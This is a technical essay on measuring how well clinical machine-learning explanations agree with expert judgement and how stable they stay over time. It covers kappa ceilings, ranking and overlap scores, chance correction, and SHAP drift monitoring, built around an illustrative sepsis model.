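Each question needs its own ceiling, because experts agree more on some questions than on others. Zapf and colleagues asked four senior pathologists to re-examine 50 breast cancer biopsies without knowing the original diagnosis. Observed agreement ranged from 96% on the tumour's oestrogen receptor group to 10% on its proliferation rate, a measure of how fast the cells are dividing. The range is partly due to the number of possible answers, since people agree more often when they have fewer options. But the pathologists agreed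 no more on questions that involved counting than on those that involved only estimation, so a question that looks more objective does not necessarily have a higher ceiling.

A ceiling estimated from a few doctors and a few dozen cases is uncertain. Zapf and colleagues recommend a bootstrap interval, which involves drawing cases at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, recalculating the coefficient, and doing this about a thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. In their simulations, the usual formula for Fleiss' kappa gave intervals that missed the true value too often.

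### Four specialists and 50 intensive-care episodes

A November 2026 study by Yeo and colleagues shows how low the ceiling can be. Their method summarises an intensive-care model's reasoning as clinical concepts, such as worsening kidney injury, rather than individual readings at particular hours. They had a language model turn each kind of analysis into a short note about the patient's risk of death. Four specialists, each with at least ten years' experience, then compared the notes for 50 intensive-care episodes, with ties allowed.

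The specialists answered two questions without knowing which method had produced which note. After locking those answers, they saw the analyses behind the notes and judged which note reported its own analysis more accurately. The paper calls this quality faithfulness, but it is narrower than fidelity, because a note can report an analysis accurately even if the analysis misdescribes the model. An automatic judge, the language model GPT-4o, answered the same questions.

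| Which note... | Specialists' majority (concepts / readings / tie) | Automatic judge (concepts / readings / tie) | Fleiss' kappa among specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| identifies clinical concepts better? | 39 / 4 / 7 | 33 / 15 / 2 | 0.04 |
| is more useful for deciding next steps? | 23 / 9 / 18 | 32 / 18 / 0 | 0.18 |
| is truer to its source? | 4 / 4 / 42 | 15 / 11 / 24 | −0.06 |

A majority of 39 to 4 is compatible with a kappa near zero because all four specialists usually preferred the concept note, each in 30 to 38 of the 50 episodes. At those rates, two specialists would agree about 51% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.04 means that they agreed about 53% of the time. They therefore agreed on which episodes were exceptions barely more than chance would predict.

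Yeo and colleagues attribute the low kappas partly to ties, which the specialists used very differently. On the third question, one called 45 ties and another called none. Yeo and colleagues also point out that when two specialists both picked a side on the first question, they agreed 68% of the time. But chance alone would have produced agreement of about 65%, because about 77% of the votes that picked a side went to the concept notes.

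On the first two questions, the automatic judge favoured the same option overall as the specialists' majorities. On the third, the majorities split 4 to 4, so there was no overall preference to match. Within episodes, the judge's agreement with individual specialists was close to chance, with average Cohen's kappas of −0.03, −0.01 and 0.08. Always picking the concept note would have matched the majorities' overall preference too, so the match is weak evidence that software could replace the specialists.

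A panel like this could tell the hospital which style of explanation its doctors prefer, but its judgements would not be a reliable reference for individual patients, because a model's score on each case would depend mainly on which doctor judged it.

### Agreement about format

*Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (Hossain, Khan and colleagues, March 2026) found much higher agreement. Ten clinicians saw three patient cases with several kinds of explanation and rated the usefulness of each kind from 1 to 5. Charts of the model's overall SHAP values averaged 4.5, counterfactuals 4.2 and LIME explanations 3.1. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between raters, was 0.71. The paper calls this substantial, but by a common convention in social science, a value between 0.67 and 0.80 supports only tentative conclusions. The paper describes the study as an exploratory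 pilot.

The ten clinicians judged formats. One of them praised counterfactuals as practical guidance for counselling patients, a view that does not require deciding whether cholesterol should have driven a particular prediction. Formats are also easy to tell apart, which makes agreement easier. Yeo and colleagues' specialists had a harder task, because the same language model had written both notes about the same patient. The gap between 0.71 and 0.04 therefore does not mean that the ten clinicians were better judges than the four specialists.

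Format can have a large effect on ratings. In *CHiRPE*, Fong, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 28 clinical experts to rate different presentations of SHAP results from a model that predicts the risk of psychosis from interviews. Standard charts of influential words averaged 2.18 out of 5 for interpretability, while a chart of symptoms with a written summary averaged 4.32. The summary also added context and a quotation from the interview, so the formats differed in content as well as layout. Ratings of how well each format fitted clinical intuition followed the same pattern, although that question seems to be about content.

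Yeo and colleagues found a similar effect. When they removed the concepts' ready-made names, such as "progressive AKI" (acute kidney injury), from the language model's input, the automatic judge's preference for the concept notes on the first question shrank from 33–15 to 24–23.

If a hospital redesigned its alert screen in the same month as a model update, doctors could rate the model's explanations much higher even if they had become worse. The hospital should keep the layout fixed between versions and ask doctors about the content directly, for example whether lactate should have raised a particular patient's risk.

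### Telling two prostate-cancer models apart

Even with a fixed layout, experts may not recognise which model follows their own profession's rules. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (Vallon, Overman and colleagues, 2025) studied models that predict whether a patient will be alive ten years after treatment for prostate cancer. An ordinary model sometimes predicted better survival for a more advanced cancer when everything else was equal.

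In one study, researchers surveyed five clinicians about how an increase in each feature should affect survival. From the majority answers and further discussion with a clinical colleague, they chose nine features, including age and cancer stage, for which an increase should only ever lower survival. They then trained a model constrained to obey these rules. With the full training data, it predicted as well as the unconstrained model. When they reversed the rules, performance fell at every size of training set, which is good evidence that the clinicians' criteria were sound.

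Six clinicians then compared the two kinds of model on 216 patients, each reviewing 36. For each patient they saw two SHAP bar charts, each with one model's five most important features, and chose the one that showed the better prediction. They had watched a ten-minute training video and completed a comprehension check, but nobody had told them how the models differed. Vallon and colleagues used models trained on only 400 patients, and selected pairs of models whose SHAP values differed widely.

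The clinicians chose the constrained model 47.7% of the time, with a 95% interval of 41.2% to 54.2%, so they showed no overall preference for it. Their average confidence was about 2.6 out of 5 whichever model they chose. But they chose the constrained model more often when the two models' SHAP values for the patient were further apart. Each extra unit of distance raised the odds of choosing it by about a third ($p = 0.031$).

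Vallon and colleagues take this trend as first evidence that clinicians can tell such models apart. I think it supports a weaker conclusion, that large differences are easier to notice. If clinicians could recognise the constrained model, the overall figure should also have been above 50%. The charts may partly explain why it was not, because the rules describe how a prediction changes as a feature increases, but a bar chart for one patient shows each feature at a single value.

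The ceiling on agreement is also unknown, because only one clinician saw each patient. The clinicians may have been guessing, or they may have held firm but conflicting views. If all six had judged a shared set of about 30 patients, kappa would have helped to distinguish these possibilities. The result gives the hospital reason not to treat elicitation methods as interchangeable, because a model can satisfy experts' written criteria and still be chosen in only half of their head-to-head comparisons.

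### Good reasons to disagree

A low kappa can come from careless answers or a vague question, but also from real differences of opinion. Sepsis has no agreed definition, so some disagreement about what should drive an alert is likely. Suppose the hospital's emergency doctors rank lactate first because they see patients before treatment, while its intensive-care doctors rank heart rate first because treatment has often already changed the lactate. Averaging their rankings would put the two features level, a view neither group holds.

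The hospital can find out which kind of disagreement it has by giving each doctor some of the same cases again a few weeks later. Statisticians call a doctor's agreement with their own earlier answers intra-rater reliability. If doctors repeat their own answers 90% of the time but match colleagues only 65% of the time, most of the disagreement reflects stable views. If they repeat their own answers only 65% of the time, the question or the method needs to be improved.

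Where the views are stable, the hospital should store each doctor's answer with their specialty and score explanations against each group separately. Recruiting only like-minded doctors could raise the ceiling, but the reference would then represent fewer of the people who use the alerts. Geijer and colleagues similarly point out that raters with a range of experience represent the wider population of raters better than experts alone.

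In Yeo and colleagues' study, the specialists could choose whether to open the raw patient data and charts, so two of them might have judged the same note on different evidence. A reference should therefore record what each expert saw.

### When the standard itself changes

Experts' views also change over time. Showing experts the same cases again after a few weeks and after a year helps to distinguish a change of opinion from ordinary inconsistency. If the hospital's doctors repeat 90% of their answers after three weeks but only 70% after a year, their opinions have probably changed.

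Between June and November, the sepsis committee came to agree with the model's emphasis on heart rate. New research may have persuaded its members, but so may five months of reading the model's explanations. If the explanations persuaded them, the rise in agreement would be little evidence that the model was right. To help distinguish these causes, the hospital could ask doctors elsewhere who have never used the system to judge the same cases, and ask its own committee to record the evidence for its decision.

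A revised guideline is easier to handle because the change is dated and written down. If the reference consists of written criteria, software can apply the new version to every stored case. For instance, if a future edition of SOFA lowered its first platelet threshold to 100,000, Yeo and colleagues could relabel their whole dataset without asking a clinician. If doctors had marked the cases by hand, they would have to judge the affected ones again.

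### Frozen and renewable references

A hospital can respond to these changes by freezing its reference or by renewing it. With a frozen reference, every model version is compared with the same judgements on the same cases, so a change in the score has to come from the model or its explanations. But the judgements become outdated, and a model may eventually score badly for following current medicine. Renewing the reference keeps it current but takes more of the experts' time, and scores can then change because the experts have changed.

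Renewing judgements works only if the hospital knows when and how it obtained each one. In *Expert Monitoring*, Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2024) propose a similar record for a related purpose, listing events that experts think could make a model's predictions go wrong. Each entry names the model and its version, and states how sure the expert is. For example, an expert who is confident about the effect of a marketing campaign might estimate the customers' average age at 18, with a spread of 1. In simulations, the method could identify the right event even from inaccurate estimates if the expert had said they were unsure. Experts can update their estimates under the proposal, but Leest and colleagues had not yet tested it with practitioners.

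The hospital's entries would need the date, the expert's specialty and confidence, the exact question, the guideline in force, and whether the expert had seen the model's output. Staff will leave, so each renewal should include some old cases that both new and remaining members judge. Krippendorff's alpha can handle the resulting missing judgements, provided doctors are not skipping the hardest cases.

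The safest arrangement is to keep the January judgements unchanged, add each renewal as a new dated set, and score every model version against both. Suppose the top feature in the explanation matches the experts' choice on this many of 100 cases:

| | January reference | November reference |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 80 | 57 |
| Version 2 | 55 | 78 |

A hospital that kept only the latest reference would have recorded 80 in January and 78 in November, and probably concluded that little had changed. The full table shows that the model moved away from the January standard and that the experts then moved towards the model.

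## Scoring agreement between explanations and experts

The January and November table shows how often an explanation's top feature matches the experts' choice. This measure is simple but crude, because it ignores the explanation's other features. Researchers have devised scores that use more of the explanation, but each ignores some kinds of disagreement.

Suppose the illustrative sepsis model has ten inputs. For one patient, the sepsis committee ranks the inputs by how much they should matter. The average risk is 8% and this patient's is 44%, and SHAP divides the 36-point difference among the inputs.

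| Feature | Committee's rank | SHAP points | Rank by size of SHAP points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate | 1 | +12 | 1 |
| Heart rate | 2 | +7 | 3 |
| Respiratory rate | 3 | +5 | 5 |
| Blood pressure | 4 | +6 | 4 |
| Temperature | 5 | −4 | 6 |
| White cell count | 6 | +3 | 7 |
| Creatinine | 7 | −2 | 8 |
| Oxygen saturation | 8 | +1 | 9 |
| Age | 9 | +8 | 2 |
| Site code | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The committee's top three features are lactate, heart rate and respiratory rate, and it expects all three to raise this patient's risk. The explanation's top three are lactate, age and heart rate, so the lists share two features.

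### Lists, order and direction

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) based several scores on interviews with 25 data scientists about what makes two explanations of the same prediction disagree. Twenty-one said explanations disagree when their top features differ, 19 when they show a feature affecting the prediction in opposite directions, and 18 when they order the top features differently. All but one thought that raw values from different explanation methods were not comparable. The paper used its scores to compare explanation methods, but the same scores can be used to compare an explanation with an expert's ranking.

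The table applies these scores, and two other common ones, to the patient above. The top-feature scores use lists of three ($k = 3$).

| Score | Definition | This patient | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-$k$ overlap | Shared features divided by $k$ | 2/3 = 0.67 | Order and direction |
| Jaccard similarity | Shared features divided by all features on either list | 2/4 = 0.50 | Order and direction |
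| Rank agreement | Features in the same position on both lists, divided by $k$ | 1/3 = 0.33 | Direction, and how far apart the positions are |
| Sign agreement | Shared features with the same direction, divided by $k$ | 2/3 = 0.67 | Order |
| Rank correlation (Spearman) | Similarity of the two full rankings | 0.65 | Direction, and whether mismatches are near the top |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs in the same order in both rankings | 37/45 = 0.82 | Direction, and whether the pair matters |
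| Attribution share | Points on the committee's top three divided by all points, ignoring signs | 24/48 = 0.50 | Direction, and whether one feature has all the credit |

One explanation of one patient scores anywhere from 0.33 to 0.82 depending on the score used, so an agreement figure means little unless the hospital says which score it chose. The level expected by chance also differs between scores, since random rankings average 0.5 on pairwise rank agreement but 0 on Spearman's correlation.

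If experts mark features instead of ranking them, the two lists can differ in length. Precision is the share of the explanation's features that the experts marked, and recall is the share of the marked features that the explanation includes. If the committee had marked blood pressure as well as its top three, the explanation's top three would have a precision of 2/3 and a recall of 2/4. Neither measure is enough alone, because an explanation that lists every feature has perfect recall and one that lists only lactate has perfect precision. The F1 score combines the two measures, and for the explanation's top three it would be 0.57. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), a study of hate-speech detection, includes the formula $2J/(1+J)$ for converting Jaccard similarity $J$ into F1. Reporting both scores for a single case therefore adds no information beyond either one.

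Spearman's correlation uses the gap $d_i$ between the two ranks of each feature:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 58}{10 \times 99} \approx 0.65$$

Age contributes 49 of the 58, because the committee ranks it ninth and the explanation ranks it second. The formula gives the same weight to every position. Reversing the committee's top three features would give a correlation of 0.95, and so would reversing its bottom three, which no doctor would care about. NDCG, a ranking score that the next section uses for stability, gives more weight to the top positions. Alternatively, the hospital can calculate the correlation only for features that the committee has strong views about.

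The attribution share also depends on whether the signs of the attributions are included. The committee's top three have 24 of 48 points when signs are ignored, a share of 0.50. When signs are included, they have 24 of 36 points, and the share rises to 0.67.

A feature's share of the attribution can also change when the software switches from probabilities to log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), even if the model stays the same. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, audited language models that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. In one of the paper's examples, two cues support the same answer, and removing one lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8 but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943.

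### Marked words and outlined regions

For images, evaluators often compare the highlighted area with a region that an expert has outlined. The usual score is intersection over union (IoU), which is Jaccard similarity applied to pixels. IoU does not distinguish an explanation that is too broad from one that is in the wrong place. Suppose a radiologist outlines 100 pixels. A heatmap that highlights 400 pixels, including all of hers, has an IoU of 100/400 = 0.25. A heatmap that highlights 100 pixels but only 40 of hers has an IoU of 40/160, also 0.25. Recall, the share of her pixels that the heatmap highlights, is 1.0 for the first heatmap and 0.4 for the second.

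The Pointing Game checks only whether the explanation's top pixel falls inside the region the expert marked. If that region covers half the image, even a random pixel succeeds half the time.

Both IoU and top-$k$ overlap need a cut-off that turns scores into a selection. AUROC and average precision use the whole ranking instead. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen marked feature ranks above a randomly chosen unmarked one. For the patient above, the committee's top three rank above the other features in 18 of 21 pairwise comparisons, so AUROC is 0.86, where chance is 0.5. Average precision is the mean of the precision at each marked feature's position in the explanation's ranking. The committee's top three are in positions 1, 3 and 5, so average precision is $(1/1 + 2/3 + 3/5)/3 \approx 0.76$.

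A respectable AUROC can be misleading when experts mark very little of the input. In a set of news sentences described below, experts marked an average of 1.7 of about 31 words in each biased sentence, and the best average AUROC was 0.69. With that score, about nine unmarked words rank above a typical marked one, so a reader who saw only the top three words would often see none of the experts' choices.

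These scores also require a rule for words or features that only some experts marked. Delaunay counted words that at least two of three annotators had highlighted. *Disagreeing Rationales* also includes softer scores, which keep the degree of agreement on each word and are higher when an explanation gives more weight to words that more annotators marked. A soft score suits a panel whose members have good reasons to disagree, because a majority vote would discard the minority's view.

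### Correcting for chance

Two random lists of three from ten features share $3 \times 3/10 = 0.9$ features on average, which is an overlap of 0.30. An overlap of 0.67 is therefore less impressive than it looks. Kuncheva's index, also called the consistency index, corrects for this. With $d$ features in total and $r$ shared between two lists of length $k$,

$$I_C = \frac{rd - k^2}{k(d-k)} = \frac{2 \times 10 - 9}{3 \times 7} \approx 0.52$$

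The index works like kappa, with 0 for chance-level overlap and 1 for identical lists. It comes from research on whether algorithms select the same features from different samples of data. *Stabilizing Sparse Cox Model using Clinical Structures in Electronic Medical Records* (2014) used it alongside Jaccard similarity to measure this. *An information theoretic approach to quantify the stability of feature selection* (2024) says the two appear to be the most widely accepted scores for such lists.

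The agreement ceiling needs the same correction. Suppose pairs of committee members have an average overlap of 0.75 across many patients, and the explanations average 0.67 on the same patients. The correction lowers the experts' figure to $(0.75 - 0.30)/0.70 \approx 0.64$. The explanations reach 89% of the ceiling before correction and 81% after it, because some of the agreement in both figures was due to chance.

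Lists of top features overlap more by chance when they include a larger share of the features. In one comparison, *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* used the top five of seven features in data on criminal defendants. Two such lists must share at least three features, so their overlap can't fall below 0.60, and random lists average 0.71.

*A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) describes a 2020 sepsis study in which physicians ranked the key features before seeing LIME's explanation. The physicians agreed with the model's prediction in 87% of cases, and LIME matched at least two of their features in 69%. If there were ten features to choose from, two random lists of three would share at least two features 18% of the time, and two random lists of five would do so 90% of the time. The 69% match rate could therefore be well above or well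 below chance, depending on the length of the lists.

For lists of different lengths, Bommert and Rahnenführer (2020), in *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features*, give a more general version. With lists $V_1$ and $V_2$ chosen from $p$ features, it is

$$\frac{|V_1 \cap V_2| - |V_1||V_2|/p}{\sqrt{|V_1||V_2|} - |V_1||V_2|/p}$$

If the committee marks four features and the explanation's top three include two of them, the score is $(2 - 1.2)/(3.46 - 1.2) \approx 0.35$. The square root prevents a short list from scoring 1 just because all its features also appear in a longer list.

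Both formulas assume that every feature is equally likely to appear by chance. In a sepsis ward, lactate and heart rate might be on nearly every list. An explanation method that gave every patient the same list could then score well without reflecting anything about the individual. The hospital can check for this by scoring each explanation against the experts' judgement of a different patient. If explanations average 0.67 against judgements of the same patient and 0.60 against judgements of a different one, most of the agreement is not specific to the patient.

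### Two features with the same information

Suppose the ten inputs include both systolic pressure and mean arterial pressure, which are closely correlated. The committee's top three inputs are lactate, mean arterial pressure and heart rate, while the explanation's top three are lactate, systolic pressure and age. The overlap is 0.33, or only 0.05 after correcting for chance, although the explanation and the committee both cite low blood pressure.

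Bommert and Rahnenführer address this by treating features as exchangeable if their similarity exceeds a threshold, which they set at 0.9 in one experiment. Each feature can match at most one counterpart. Their generalised version of an earlier score lets several features match the same one, so a long, repetitive list could get a perfect score against a short one. They also recalculate chance agreement, because exchangeable features make chance matches more likely. In the blood-pressure example, the expected number of shared features rises from 0.90 to 1.01, and the corrected score rises from 0.05 to 0.50.

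The committee should approve each pair of exchangeable features on medical grounds rather than rely on a correlation threshold alone. If nearly all patients at the smaller site had high lactate, the site code and lactate might pass the threshold, and an explanation that relied on the site code would be scored as if it had relied on lactate. The hospital should also recheck the correlations when its patient population changes.

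Correlated features can also divide the credit between them. If the hospital added a second, nearly identical lactate reading, SHAP might split the original 12 points into 6 and 6. Lactate would drop from first place to below age and heart rate, even though the model relied on it as much as before. Adding the points within each approved group before ranking avoids this.

### The right features in the wrong direction

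If the explanation gave lactate −12 points instead of +12, sign agreement would fall from 0.67 to 0.33, but the patient's overlap, Jaccard similarity, rank correlation and attribution share would not change. A data scientist interviewed for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* described a similar case, in which one explanation treated bankruptcy as a reason to refuse a loan and another as a reason not to.

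Sign agreement should be interpreted carefully because a SHAP score can change sign when the average it is measured against changes. When average lactate rises from 1.5 to 2, as in the first section's example, the score for a patient with a lactate of 1.8 falls from +2.4 points to −1.6. The hospital should therefore tell experts which average the explanation uses and should not count sign changes in very small scores.

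### Severe errors behind a good average

Suppose the explanations from version 1 of the sepsis model have an overlap of 2/3 with the experts' lists for each of 100 patients. Version 2 has a perfect overlap for 45 patients, 2/3 for another 45, and zero for the remaining ten. The average rises from 0.67 to 0.75, but ten patients now have explanations that share nothing with the experts' lists. The hospital would see this if it reported the share of patients with zero overlap alongside the average.

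Overlap also penalises all wrong features equally. Replacing respiratory rate with temperature lowers the score as much as replacing it with the site code, although only the site code suggests a defect that could harm patients. The hospital can solve this by keeping a separate list of unacceptable features, counting how often one appears in the top three, and reviewing each such case even if the average overlap is excellent.

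Delaunay used a similar measure on 300 synthetic emergency notes, a third of which contained alarming wording that was irrelevant to the diagnosis. Delaunay measured how many top-ranked words matched real clinical signs and how many fell inside the irrelevant wording. An explanation could therefore lose marks for citing the irrelevant wording, even if it also cited the right signs.

### Expert-drawn zones in chemistry

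Features in chemical spectra are extremely correlated. In X-ray fluorescence, an instrument records the energies of the X-rays that a sample emits. Each element produces peaks at known energies, and each peak covers many neighbouring, nearly identical readings. In *Spectral Model Explainer*, Ribeiro, Melquiades and colleagues (2026) therefore scored explanations by zones that experts had drawn around the expected signals. For a soil fertility classifier, the ten readings that one standard method ranked highest all came from two zones, calcium and iron.

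They used eight real datasets, six from X-ray fluorescence and two from gamma-ray measurements. The samples included banknotes, milk, soil and tomato. Each dataset had 50 to 407 samples and 9 to 22 zones. On each, they trained a linear classifier (partial least squares), a support vector machine and a small neural network.

The researchers compared their own method, SMX, with permutation importance, SHAP and VIP. The VIP score was available only for the linear classifier. SMX replaces the readings in a zone with typical values and measures how much the predictions change. Permutation importance shuffles one reading at a time across samples. SMX ranks conditions attached to zones, such as a calcium signal above some level, while the other methods rank individual readings. To compare the methods, the researchers converted every ranking into a ranking of zones, ordered by where each zone first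 appeared.

Experts had classified each zone as plausible or implausible for the task. The agreement rate at depth $k$ is the share of the top $k$ zones that are plausible:

$$\text{agreement}(k) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbb{1}[z_i \in Z_{\text{plausible}}]$$

If only the third zone in a ranking is implausible, the ranking scores 1, 1, 0.67 and 0.75 at the first four depths. Ribeiro and colleagues plotted these rates and compared the areas under the curves. The table gives the median difference across datasets, where a negative value means SMX did better.

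| Classifier | SHAP minus SMX | Permutation importance minus SMX | VIP minus SMX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.000 (p = 0.500) | +0.036 (p = 0.999) | +0.002 (p = 0.844) |
| Support vector machine | −0.420 (p = 0.046) | +0.056 (p = 0.999) | not applicable |
| Neural network | −0.421 (p = 0.016) | −0.276 (p = 0.023) | not applicable |

SMX matched the experts' judgement more closely than SHAP did on the two non-linear classifiers, and more closely than permutation importance did on the neural networks. The other four comparisons showed no detectable difference. Because the areas cover several depths, a difference of 0.42 does not mean 42 percentage points of agreement.

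The three significant results are tentative. A standard correction for seven comparisons would require a p-value below about 0.007, and with only eight datasets this test cannot give one below 0.008. Two of the eight neural networks also did no better than always guessing the more common class. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that explanations of such models tend to present background noise as real signals, and recommend checking a model's performance before interpreting its explanations.

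The scores also depend on how the experts drew the zones. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that SMX's agreement partly reflects the quality of the zones, because SMX can only select from those zones. Suppose an explanation ranks calcium first and a background zone second, so its agreement rate at depth two is 0.5. If the experts had split the calcium zone in half, both halves might rank above the background, and the rate would be 1.0. The rate also depends on the proportion of zones that are plausible. If 15 of 20 were plausible, a random ranking would average 0.75. A hospital that groups its features should therefore fix the groups before it scores any model, and use the same ones for every version.

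### Whether agreement comes at the cost of fidelity

On the neural networks, SMX agreed with the experts more than SHAP did, but SHAP had the higher fidelity score (p = 0.009). Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) had earlier reported a similar trade-off for text in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*. They compared explanations made of single words, pairs of words, and pairs of phrases. They produced each type with three attribution techniques, for two language models (BERT and BART) and two tasks, which gave 12 comparisons of the three types. The tasks were judging whether one sentence follows from another and checking claims against evidence.

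To measure comprehensiveness, Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein removed the same number of top-ranked words for each type of explanation and counted how often the model's answer changed. Single words did best in seven comparisons, word pairs in five, and phrase pairs in none. But phrase pairs and word pairs matched human annotations better than single words, which often did worse than a random selection. They suggest that phrases include extra words that make sense to people but contribute little to the prediction, and conclude that the most faithful explanations might be less plausible to users.

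Sufficiency did not show the same trade-off. When the model saw only the selected words, phrase pairs preserved its answer best in seven of the 12 comparisons. Whether there is a trade-off therefore depends on the fidelity test. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, the choice of test can also change how explanations rank. The annotation format may have helped the phrase pairs too, because the annotators had linked parts of one text to parts of the other.

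Chen, Zhang and colleagues found no consistent relationship between agreement and a different measure of fidelity in *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection* (July 2026). They trained four language models to detect biased news sentences, each once in the ordinary way and once with an extra reward for attending to the words that experts had marked. They measured agreement by AUROC. To measure fidelity, they masked the marked words and tested how much of the original signal returned when they restored up to 30 of the model's attention heads, the components that direct information between words.

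Some models with high agreement had low recovery, and some with low agreement had high recovery. This is not a direct retest of the 2024 result, because recovery from a few attention heads measures how concentrated the model's computation is, not whether a particular set of highlighted words is faithful. Eight configurations are also too few to establish a relationship or rule one out, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

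The extra training did not reliably raise agreement either. For the smaller BERT model, it raised AUROC from 0.623 to 0.658 on the data used to choose the training's strength, but lowered it from 0.583 to 0.566 on the test data. The best AUROC rose for only one of the four models. A hospital therefore can't assume that agreement and fidelity will move together or in opposite directions, and should measure both for each version of the model.

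### From single cases to a summary

The hospital should score agreement for each case and then average the scores. If it pooled the marked features from all cases instead, a patient with twelve marked features would count four times as much as a patient with three. It should report separate averages for groups where agreement could differ, such as the main building and the smaller site, and for correct and incorrect predictions.

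DFKI's catalogue cites a recommendation to score explanations only for predictions that are correct and sufficiently confident, so that the explanation method isn't penalised for the model's mistakes. Delaunay likewise measured agreement only on correct predictions. This is reasonable for comparing explanation methods, but a hospital monitoring a model also needs to examine the explanations of wrong predictions, because they can help show why the model failed.

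*Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) reports that explanations of correct predictions tended to mention more of the evidence for the prediction, and less of the evidence against it, than explanations of incorrect predictions did. Combining the two groups can hide a decline, as in this example with 100 patients.

| | Correct predictions | Incorrect predictions | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
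| Version 1 | 0.75 (80 patients) | 0.35 (20 patients) | 0.67 |
| Version 2 | 0.72 (90 patients) | 0.30 (10 patients) | 0.68 |

Agreement fell in both groups, but the overall average rose because version 2 made fewer mistakes. The hospital should also separate false alerts from missed cases. Missed cases produce no alert, so the hospital has to include patients who never triggered one.

Accuracy cannot replace any of these scores. *T-FIX* (2025) measured how well language models' written explanations matched expert criteria. It found no consistent association between that match and accuracy across six models, although it had enough data to detect a moderate correlation.

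Each average needs an uncertainty interval. Delaunay calculated some intervals by resampling whole cases, which is right here because features from one patient are not independent. A hundred patients with three top features each provide fewer than 300 independent observations. If a patient has several alerts, the hospital should resample patients rather than alerts.

If overlap varies between patients with a standard deviation of 0.3, an average over 100 patients has a 95% interval of about ±0.06. The smaller site would contribute about 14 of those patients, so its interval would be about ±0.16. A score of 0.60 there against 0.67 overall could easily be due to chance, so the hospital may need to sample patients from small groups at a higher rate than those from large ones.

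Two versions are easier to compare on the same patients, because the hospital can then resample the change in each patient's score. Suppose agreement rises by 0.05 from one version to the next, with each version scored on 100 patients. If the versions are scored on different patients, the interval for the change runs from about −0.03 to 0.13. If they are scored on the same patients, and the change varies between patients with a standard deviation of 0.2, the interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.09.

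## Measuring how much explanations change over time

Experts have time to judge explanations for only a sample of patients, but software can compare every new explanation with earlier ones. Because this comparison measures stability rather than correctness, it can't replace a fidelity or agreement score. It can show a hospital where to look for problems, but only if the hospital knows whether the patients, the model or both have changed.

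Suppose the example hospital keeps version 1 of its sepsis model after installing version 2. It can then run either version on January's patients or June's. The table gives the average absolute SHAP score, in points. All scores use the same background data.

| | January patients | June patients |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | lactate 10, heart rate 6 | lactate 6, heart rate 6 |
| Version 2 | lactate 5, heart rate 12 | lactate 3, heart rate 12 |

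In the top row, only the patients change, and lactate's average falls from 10 points to 6 because fewer of June's patients have unusual lactate readings. In the January column, only the model changes, and the average falls from 10 to 5. A dashboard that compares January's live explanations with June's shows the diagonal drop from 10 to 3, but can't show which change caused it.

The hospital can divide those 7 points between the two causes, but the split depends on which changes first. If the patients change first, they account for 4 points and the model for 3. If the model changes first, it accounts for 5 and the patients for 2. Averaging the two orders gives 3 points to the patients and 4 to the model. SHAP averages over orders in the same way to divide a prediction among features.

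The choice of measure also depends on whether the model or the patients changed. When only the model changes, each patient has an old and a new explanation, which the hospital can compare using the overlap and rank scores it uses for experts. When the patients change, it has to compare averages or whole distributions of explanations.

### Amazon's ranking score

Amazon SageMaker, a cloud service for building and running machine-learning models, compares averages. Its Clarify tool calculates SHAP values, and its Model Monitor tool checks at intervals whether the features' ranking has changed. The score is normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production*, a documentation page from Amazon's cloud business, defines as

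$$\text{NDCG} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m} a(f'_i)/\log_2(i+1)}{\sum_{i=1}^{m} a(f_i)/\log_2(i+1)}$$

Here $a(f)$ is feature $f$'s attribution in the training data, $f_i$ is the feature ranked $i$th in the training data, and $f'_i$ is the feature ranked $i$th in the live data. The logarithm gives higher positions more weight. A score of 1 means the ranking has not changed, and Clarify raises an alert when the score is below 0.90.

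AWS's example is an invented college admissions model.

| Applicant's feature | Average in training | Average after deployment |
|---|---|---|
| SAT score | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Grade average | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Class rank | 0.05 | 0.70 |

The live order is class rank, grade average, SAT score. The three logarithms are 1, 1.585 and 2, so

$$\text{NDCG} = \frac{0.05/1 + 0.50/1.585 + 0.70/2}{0.70/1 + 0.50/1.585 + 0.05/2} = \frac{0.715}{1.040} \approx 0.69$$

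This complete reversal triggers the alert. If just the SAT score and the grade average had swapped places, the score would have been 0.93 and there would have been no alert, even though the model's main reason had changed.

With these three attributions, the score can only fall to 0.69, and a random order averages 0.85. If the three features had been equally important in training, every order would have scored 1. A threshold of 0.90 can therefore be strict for one model and lenient for another.

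The live attributions affect the score only through their order. If the SAT score's live attribution fell to 0.36, with the grade average at 0.35 and class rank at 0.34, the score would still be 1. If the software averages absolute SHAP values, as is common, their signs are lost too, so a feature that used to raise the prediction could start lowering it by the same amount without changing the score.

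A feature with no importance in training adds nothing to the sum, whatever its rank in the live data. Suppose the sepsis model's average attributions match the ten SHAP scores in the previous section, with lactate first at 12 points and the site code last at 0. If the site code rises to second place and every other feature below lactate moves down one, NDCG is 0.92. The hospital gets no alert, although the site code, which records the building that admitted the patient, is now the model's second most important feature.

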